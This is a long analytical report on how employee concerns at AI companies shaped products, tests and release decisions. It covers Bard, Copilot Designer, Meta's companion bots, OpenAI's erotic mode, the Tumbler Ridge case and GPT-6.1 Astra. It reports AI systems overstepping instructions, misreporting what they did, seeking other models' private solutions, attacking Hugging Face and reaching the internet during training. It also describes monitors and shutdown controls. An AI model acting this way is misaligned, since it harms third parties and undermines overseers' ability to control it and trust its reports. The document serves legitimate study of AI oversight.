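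A model can be warm without being sycophantic, because it can disagree kindly. GPT-5.2's results in the City University and King's College study are evidence that OpenAI had restored some warmth without returning to GPT-4o's level of risk. The growth target therefore did not undo the main safety improvement, at least in that version.

OpenAI also let users choose ChatGPT's default personality. It had promised this in its first explanation of the HH failure, and by late 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This helps people who want bluntness, but someone vulnerable to flattery can select the friendliest setting. A personality can also affect people who never choose it, as the "Nerdy" option did.

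OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune estimated this at about 100,000 people, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000. Low use is the best-documented reason for the retirement, since Altman had said in August that usage would help determine its timing. Lawsuits may also have contributed. At least 13 alleging harm from GPT-4o had been filed by October 2026. There is no evidence that the testers' objections to HH played a part.

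### Whether testers can now stop a launch

In the May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on people's judgement, even if A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop it.

Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had kept its promises, because the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes. OpenAI had promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations, and the August 2026 system card does report results that got worse. It is unclear whether the company ever introduced its proposed "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before its release.

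The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, who by then led safety systems at OpenAI, said it was not reliable enough to release safely.

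Deception was on OpenAI's list in May 2025, when the company still used its deception tests mostly to track progress. A poor result has since helped stop a major launch, so the company appears to have kept at least that part of its promise. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, also attributes the cancellation to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

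OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that autumn. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company's AI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due the same week, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The company had already begun blocking even internal use of its most capable models until they passed alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links its stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face attack and the model's hacking ability, not to the HH update.

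GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on formal tests, so its cancellation does not show what would happen if experts disliked a model that had scored well. Since April 2025, no OpenAI launch is publicly known to have been stopped by a spot check alone.

The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that testers still lack this power. HH was one of several candidates for the same update. If the Model Behavior team rejected a candidate today, OpenAI could release another instead, and users would never know about the objection.

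## Disputed products at Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Objections to a whole product, or to a rule that covers every user, are harder to keep private than objections to one version of an update. Such disputes sometimes leave a public record of press reports, letters and legal filings. These sources mostly reflect critics' views, so they are better evidence that staff objected to a decision than of why executives went ahead.

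The order of events can partly fill that gap by showing whether a company acted before or only after a newspaper, regulator or court became involved.

### Google's release of Bard

Google asked employees to try Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, shortly before the public release in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots cited in a Bloomberg report, available from Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. Another wrote in an internal discussion, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* says the warnings were made in February and seen by thousands of people. Scores of employees agreed that Google should not launch Bard.

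Bard also gave testers dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving, according to InsideHook. All of these articles relay Bloomberg's reporting, which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, so staff almost certainly gave the warnings. Others at Google, however, thought the company's safety checks worked and that Bard was safer than other chatbots.

The dispute at Google was over whether to release a chatbot that invented facts, which everyone agreed was a fault. Digital Trends reports that in March Jen Gennai, who led AI governance there, overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard could cause harm and was not ready. The objectors lost even though they had a formal evaluation to support them, unlike the GPT-4o testers, who had only their impressions to set against favourable figures.

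The person who overruled the evaluation was in charge of governance, not the product. Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but by the time of Bard, members of that team had been told "not to get in the way" of generative AI tools in development. The theory of decoupling predicts something close to this, a larger team with less power to object.

The warnings had no visible effect on the launch, and the press reports identify no later change in Bard that resulted from them. Google presumably worked on making Bard more accurate, but it had an obvious commercial reason to do so anyway. Bloomberg's report appeared about a month after the launch, too late for publicity to stop it. The strongest outside pressure before the launch came from ChatGPT's success, which gave Google a reason to hurry.

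### The prompts Microsoft blocked in Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who worked on AI products for retail customers, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he reported his findings to Microsoft's responsible AI office. Windows Central dates his internal warning to December.

His tests produced images of violence and drugs, but he was especially worried that the tool added harmful content in response to harmless requests. He wrote in a letter, described in ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, that when a user typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes included a sexualised image of a woman. A rule about what customers may ask for would not help, because the request itself is harmless.

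Jones wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool from public use until it had better safeguards, and that the company refused. He then asked it to add disclosures to the product. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked an earlier attempt to warn the public about DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems, according to an Associated Press article in The Durango Herald.

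On 6 March 2024, after about three months of trying to get the problem fixed internally, Jones sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Fortune (2024) reported that he had also met Senate staff the month before. The broadcaster CNBC repeated his tests and got similar images.

CNBC reported that Copilot Designer combined abortion terms with pictures of demons and monsters and produced images of minors using drugs. By 11 March the tool was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried them and got a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines.

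The timing is strong evidence that publicity mattered. Microsoft made no known changes during the months when Jones was using internal channels, but it blocked prompts within days of the letters. The blocked phrases also matched the subjects in CNBC's report, which makes it less likely that Microsoft was preparing the filters anyway. Jones still deserves part of the credit, because CNBC repeated tests he had devised.

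He got much less than he had asked for. Blocking a phrase works only after someone discovers that the phrase causes trouble, and the block also stops people from making an ordinary poster for either side of the abortion debate. It doesn't change the tool's underlying tendency to add sexual or violent content. Microsoft had built the tool on another company's model, so a filter may have been the easiest remedy.

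### Meta's companion chatbots

In early 2024 Meta released chatbots that could act as companions, including in romantic conversations. Staff emails and messages about the chatbots became public two years later through a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of failing to protect children. The state had obtained the emails and messages through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

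In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that created romantic characters under 18 for adult users was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, wanted to block adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Both quotations appear in The Western Journal, a conservative American site repeating the Guardian's reporting on the court filing.

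Other employees worried about the children who used the chatbots. One wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. Mark Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls, according to the filing as summarised in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

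New Mexico went further, alleging that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff", as quoted in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. That headline wrongly attributes the state's allegation to the court. According to a Reuters article republished by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, none of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg himself. Other people's messages and a meeting summary describe his views, much as the leaked documents about Facebook's feed did.

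Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". Lawyers building a case do have reason to choose the most damaging ones. But the written objections are specific, and Sinha and Davis held senior positions in child safety, so the objections are hard to dismiss as complaints from a few peripheral employees. The selection of documents casts more doubt on the account of Zuckerberg's reasons than on the evidence that his staff objected.

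About a week before the filing became public, Meta announced that it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it built a new version. This was much more restrictive than the parental controls staff had wanted in 2024. It came roughly two years after their objections, shortly before the trial, and while Congress was also investigating the chatbots.

The restriction fits the concern about young users but doesn't stop adults from creating underage characters, so it can't be counted as a response to Sinha and Davis's objection. Meta may have addressed that objection without announcing it, for example by limiting which characters users can create.

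Evidence at the trial suggested that Meta had also measured the problem. In its internal tests, the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation in nearly 70% of cases, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, an Axios article. Testers usually write prompts to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots fail in ordinary conversations. The test results are a plausible reason for the later restriction, separate from the lawsuit.

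The jury found that Meta's platform had violated state consumer protection law. By April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the court should order Meta to verify users' ages (Bloomberg Law, *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification*, 2026). The verdict did not settle who had overruled whom inside the company. But a court could impose a requirement that Meta would be unable to drop when its priorities changed, which staff could not do.

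### OpenAI's break with Replika

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI's staff were arguing about chatbot companions. Outside developers could already build products on the company's language model. One such product was Replika, an app in which users created an AI friend. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexual conversations were common.

Use of Replika grew quickly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at the app more closely. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on social media that they depended on their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research, recalled these posts in an interview with Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

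Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She and others argued in memos and on Slack that letting Replika use the model was risky. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they wanted.

OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for "adult content". The staff debate came before the ban, and no lawsuit or press scandal from the time appears in the account. Of the changes described here, this one is the most likely to have come from inside the company. But the evidence is incomplete. It rests mainly on interviews given about four years later, and nothing public shows who approved the ban or what reason they gave.

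The ban also covered only part of what worried Krueger. A companion can encourage emotional dependence without any sexual content, and a model can give dangerous advice about eating disorders in an ordinary conversation. The policy may have dealt with sexual content first because it is easier to write a rule about. Krueger later said the harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

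### The plan to allow erotic conversations

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. The company's principle was to "treat adult users like adults", essentially what Krueger's opponents had argued in 2020. Altman had not warned employees about the post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A few hours earlier OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being, and it said it would ask them how erotica might affect users.

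By the time the council discussed the feature in January 2026, OpenAI had told its members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. All the members opposed it. They expected erotica to encourage unhealthy dependence and thought minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

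OpenAI employees had raised similar concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the possibility that people would give up real relationships. Another problem was that the company's system for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to erotic content if they had all asked for it. Most presumably would not have asked, but even a small share would have been a large number of children.

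OpenAI's engineers also had trouble building the erotic ChatGPT feature. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times.

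### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, was among those who opposed the feature. She had also raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's 'Adult Mode'* that the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague.

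Beiermeister told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", a denial that Gizmodo also quotes. The evidence behind the allegation is not public. Her dismissal followed her objections, which is a reason to investigate, but the timing does not settle the dispute because employees who object can also commit misconduct.

For about two months after she left, OpenAI still planned to release the feature, so her dismissal cannot explain why the company later shelved it. The dismissal may have affected what other employees were willing to say, even if the company's account of it is correct, since research on silence at work suggests that people learn from what happens to colleagues.

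### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI first planned to launch its adult chatbot in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch without giving a date, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products but still intended to release this one. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this to the Financial Times.

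OpenAI said it shelved the chatbot to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to what the advisers and employees had worried about. But *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP article, also describes objections from investors, an FTC inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and lawsuits by families of teenagers. The same week, OpenAI announced that it was closing its video app, Sora, as part of a move away from side projects.

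Investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive. The inference is reasonable because OpenAI had continued with the plan after hearing from its staff and advisers. However, difficult engineering and a lack of attention to minor products could have led to the same decision.

Staff had some influence. The harms that employees and advisers had described made investors fear for the company's reputation, and engineers could not filter out illegal scenes, which gave managers a practical reason to delay. Most likely, the objections made the feature look too risky for the revenue it was expected to bring in. If the expected revenue had been much higher, the company might well have gone ahead despite the same concerns.

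*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that OpenAI still restricted erotic content in September 2026 and had set no date for lifting the restrictions. No release is known to have followed by December. OpenAI has not announced that it has dropped the idea, so the limit first set in 2021 remains only as a postponement.

In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). That could make it easier to keep erotic conversations away from teenagers, if the company can tell which users are teenagers. In October the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI has good reason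 not to release the erotic conversation feature while it defends those cases.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened a second one, which the company says it did not discover until the following year.

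On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Staff were concerned about one person, not about how the model behaved. The later changes mostly affected the company's procedures, so they are borderline design changes. They still belong with the other cases because the referral rules and detection thresholds determine what happens after ChatGPT's monitoring finds something dangerous.

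O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June, so the case did not meet the threshold for a referral to the police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

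According to the letter, OpenAI did this work "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. If so, OpenAI began to loosen the rule after the staff debate but before the shooting. The debate may have contributed to the change, because it exposed a case that the old rule handled badly. But the letter does not link the two, and OpenAI by then also faced lawsuits over users' suicides, which gave it another reason to review how it dealt with dangerous conversations.

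The commitments made after the shooting have a clearer cause. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the Canadian government demanded safety changes that February. In O'Leary's letter, which came two days after a meeting with ministers, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April Altman apologised to the community by letter for not alerting the police. The Next Web (2026) noted that his letter made no specific policy commitments and did not acknowledge that employees had recommended a report to the police.

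In lawsuits, plaintiffs give a harsher account of what happened in June 2025. Seven families sued in April, and 30 more complaints followed on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. According to the newer complaints, the global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and Altman approved the decision. The plaintiffs make part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

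Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. In a statement quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), he also denied that political or public relations concerns played any role. In the quoted parts, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. NPR's later version of the article (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be a better place to hear them.

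British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for its claim that the safety team was overruled. The lawsuit and the newspaper do not confirm each other on this point because both rely on the same people.

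The shooting also makes the employees' judgement look more certain than it could have been in June. If staff had reported 500 users in a year and one later attacked somebody, the other 499 reports would have sent police to people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress, and some of those visits could have ended badly. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of similar accounts OpenAI had considered, so outsiders can't judge how good this warning was compared with others. That does not excuse a badly drawn threshold, and OpenAI now says it would decide differently.

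### What prompted the changes

OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content is the only change here that followed a staff concern without any known publicity, lawsuit or public harm. The more flexible referral criteria may be another, if OpenAI's dating is right and the lawsuits over suicides did not prompt the change. Microsoft acted after press coverage, and Meta restricted teenagers' access while preparing for a trial. OpenAI held back its erotic feature before launch, but by then its investors had also objected.

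Public cases overrepresent rejected concerns, so this pattern is mainly evidence about concerns that senior people resist. Outside pressure seems to considerably affect whether and how soon the company acts on those concerns.

Outside pressure also shapes how companies fix their products. Microsoft blocked phrases on subjects a broadcaster had tested, and Meta restricted the age group at the centre of public criticism. OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints, but the version it restored still flattered people. Executives responding to a scandal have the most reason to fix what outsiders can check, and may leave the cause in place.

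Staff concerns and outside pressure can both help explain a design change. CNBC knew what to look for because Jones had spent months testing the tool, and New Mexico could quote Meta's safety staff because they had put their objections in writing. A concern that changes nothing inside a company can still affect the product later by giving a reporter, regulator or court information to use, though the harm may already have happened by then.

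| Case | Concern and channel | First response | Later change | Company's account | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | False and dangerous answers; internal messages and a risk evaluation | Governance lead overruled the evaluation; Google launched | None known to have resulted | Some staff considered the safety checks adequate | Competition from ChatGPT, which favoured a quick launch |
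| Microsoft's Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Violent and sexual images, even from harmless prompts; internal reports, then letters to the board and the FTC | Refused to withdraw the tool, according to Jones | Blocked some prompts within days of the letters | It had robust internal channels | Press tests, the letter to the FTC, contact with Senate staff |
| Meta's companion chatbots, 2024–26 | Romantic characters under 18 and minors' use of chatbots; emails and internal messages | Rejected parental controls, according to the court filing | Removed teenagers' access to companions in early 2026 | The state was cherry-picking documents | New Mexico's lawsuit, an approaching trial, investigations in Congress |
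| OpenAI and Replika, 2020–21 | Emotional dependence and dangerous advice; memos and Slack | Internal debate, with some staff defending adults' freedom | Split from Replika; ban on adult content | No public reason known | None known beyond users' posts |
| OpenAI's erotic feature, 2025–26 | Dependence, access by minors, extreme content; internal objections and an expert council | Continued with the plan | On hold indefinitely since March 2026 | It wanted long-term research first | Investors, lawsuits, an FTC inquiry |
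| OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge decision, 2025–26 | A user's violent conversations; discussion among reviewers and other staff | Banned the account without alerting police | More flexible referral criteria; further commitments after the shooting | The case did not meet the threshold then but would now | Lawsuits over suicides before the shooting; the Canadian government and new lawsuits after it |

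## How a staff concern becomes a test that can stop a release

An employee who objects to an AI system has to make the case again for each new version, and can no longer do so internally after leaving the company. If the concern becomes a test, colleagues can run it on every later model. And if failing the test stops a release, managers who want to launch must fix the model, change the test or openly make an exception.

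A test measures only what its designers chose to count, so a model can pass it while the concern staff raised remains. Companies run most of these tests themselves and write the reports on them. Those reports are the best evidence of what companies decided in 2026, but outsiders can rarely check the results or find out what staff had said beforehand.

### From a worry to a threshold

Suppose a tester says that her company's programming assistant "does more than people ask". Colleagues can't measure that, so she gives an example in which she asked the assistant to repair one file and it also deleted two others. Her team writes 200 programming tasks, each with some files that the assistant has no reason to touch, and checks afterwards whether those files are intact. The current model damages them in 12 tasks, or 6%. The team repeats the test on each new version, and managers then rule that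 no version can be released if it damages such files in more than 2% of tasks.

Many concerns never lead to a limit on a test result. Without a limit, a rise from 6% to 9% gives managers information but doesn't stop a release, which is how OpenAI mostly treated its deception tests in early 2025. Nobody can derive a specific limit, such as 2%, from the tester's remark, and managers with a launch deadline may choose one that the next model is sure to meet.

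Chance can also let a bad version through. If the limit is 2%, a version that damages files in 3% of all such tasks still has about a 28% chance of passing a test of 200 tasks. If engineers submit five equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%. This is a realistic danger because companies often choose among many candidates, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. With 2,000 tasks and the same limit, a single faulty version would pass less than 1% of the time.

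The tester's concern was also broader than damaged files. An assistant that does more than people ask might email a client or spend money. If engineers train the model to score well on the file test, it may leave files alone but still overstep in those other ways. The tester would then find it harder to raise the issue again, because the company's records would show her concern as resolved.

Companies' published safety policies set thresholds mainly for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. They commonly include a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development, and an intention not to underestimate what a model can do.

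Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily stop a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a board committee oversees their decision. The leaders can override the safety advisory group, so a release may go ahead even if an employee has persuaded the group to oppose it.

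### Anthropic's sycophancy test of 2022

Sycophancy is a broad worry that researchers learned to measure early. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) describes a test developed at Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write short biographies of imaginary users that made the users' opinions easy to guess. They put each biography before a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or AI research, and counted how often the tested model chose the answer the user would favour. The largest models did so more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and AI research questions.

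This test is easy to repeat and leaves little room for argument about the score. But it measures only one kind of sycophancy, agreeing with someone's opinion. A model could do well on the test and still praise a bad business plan, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did. Many of the questions also had no agreed answer, so the test could not measure whether a model would abandon a fact to please someone.

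In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for more kinds of sycophancy, including whether AI assistants gave up correct answers when a user questioned them and whether they praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. The researchers also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its faulty GPT-4o update two years later.

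Anthropic has since changed how it assesses sycophancy. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, gave its findings on sycophancy mostly in words and described the level as similar to that of other recent Claude models. By the time it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, the company was using automated audits, in which one model plays the user in a long conversation and another scores the transcript for sycophancy and other faults.

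The audits are closer to how people use a chatbot, but their scores are not comparable with the 2022 percentages. Scores from two audits may not be comparable either, because making the simulated user more insistent or replacing the model that does the scoring can change a score even when the tested model is the same. Anthropic can avoid this by running older models through the new audit, as it has done in later system cards. That allows comparisons within a card but doesn't create a continuous record from 2022 to the Claude models of late 2026.

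No Anthropic release is publicly known to have been stopped because of a sycophancy score. The measure has clearly influenced what the company tracks, but there is much less evidence that releases have depended on it.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company turned unexpected behaviour into new tests. The company had let some employees use an unreleased model that can work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed.

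The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that in one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it published them on an outside website. In another case, it tried to obtain other models' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

OpenAI paused access. The existing tests had missed these failures, so a failed test cannot have triggered the pause automatically. Somebody had to judge that the behaviour was serious enough to pause access. OpenAI describes this as a company decision, so it is unclear whether an employee objected or a monitoring system triggered an alert.

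OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and retrained the model to remember users' instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task and can end the session if the model tries to cross a safety boundary, and it gave employees better ways to follow the work and intervene. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

This is strong evidence that what happens when employees use a model can lead to new tests and retraining, but weaker evidence about staff concerns, because the public account doesn't include what any employee said. The new tests were based on known incidents, so a good score mainly shows that the model no longer fails in similar ways. OpenAI cautioned that tests before deployment can never fully match real use.

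### Haste and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that same month. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.

Some staff accounts suggest haste contributed. According to the New York Times article carried by DT Next, two employees had worried about poorly monitored tests, and executives had put the release schedule first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, another company, as saying researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and long-standing than they had first thought. His account is second-hand, and he did not say haste caused the problem.

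OpenAI's public explanation was different. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company acknowledged how quickly its models had improved at cybersecurity tasks, and that the attack made it realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. This describes a technical misjudgement and leaves open whether managers had ignored a warning. Both explanations may be partly right, since people in a hurry have less time to question an assumption.

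OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after the attack, which matches the two employees' reported worry. An attack on another company would probably have led to that change even if nobody had complained, so the warning deserves little credit for it. The warning does suggest that OpenAI could have acted earlier.

### Stopping and restarting training

By 18 August OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It used the time to secure its training environments and expand monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI cited both the attack and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

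Amelia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety at OpenAI, said that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today. OpenAI was thus applying to training the kind of test that can block a launch. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

Under the new monitoring rules, teams must also stop an activity if they get a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas ordinarily an employee who wants to stop something has to show that it is dangerous. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

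A few weeks later, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline got limited internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this model, staff took roughly two hours too long, unless they had first judged the alert to be false.

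OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's later account. The company stopped other runs besides the one that had caused the alarm, which suggests the halt was a decision by its leaders and not just the automatic result of a test.

By November, OpenAI had also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the delay after somebody decides to stop a run, but not the time people spend deciding, which may have caused much of the delay in September.

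### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's cancellation of the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of test results stopping a launch. The model was a planned successor to GPT-6 Astra and was separate from the research model that had reached the internet.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor and sometimes overstepped its instructions. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it also has more opportunities to do something nobody authorised. If OpenAI had relied on a single average score, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss in honesty.

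Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. The company has not published a numerical threshold that the model missed. Somebody may have had to judge how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return for more persistence.

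The decision took into account researchers' concerns about the model as well as its scores. Both supported the same decision, unlike in April 2025, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now block a launch because of an objection alone, as it has promised.

OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI responded to Astra's high capability score by adding safeguards and restricting access, but it withheld the next model because of poor alignment results. An employee's concern may therefore have very different consequences depending on whether it becomes a capability test or an alignment test.

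On 18 November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. No retrained version is known to have reached the public by early December. The company kept launching other models. *Safety*, its dated list of announcements, includes GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model introduced on 5 November.

### OpenAI's requirements of 18 November

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, each with different protections.

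| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation, no live internet access during training, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, controls on what it can reach, real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, controls built into the product, monitoring |

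The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can address a concern that nobody has managed to express as a score, provided the people writing it take the concern seriously.

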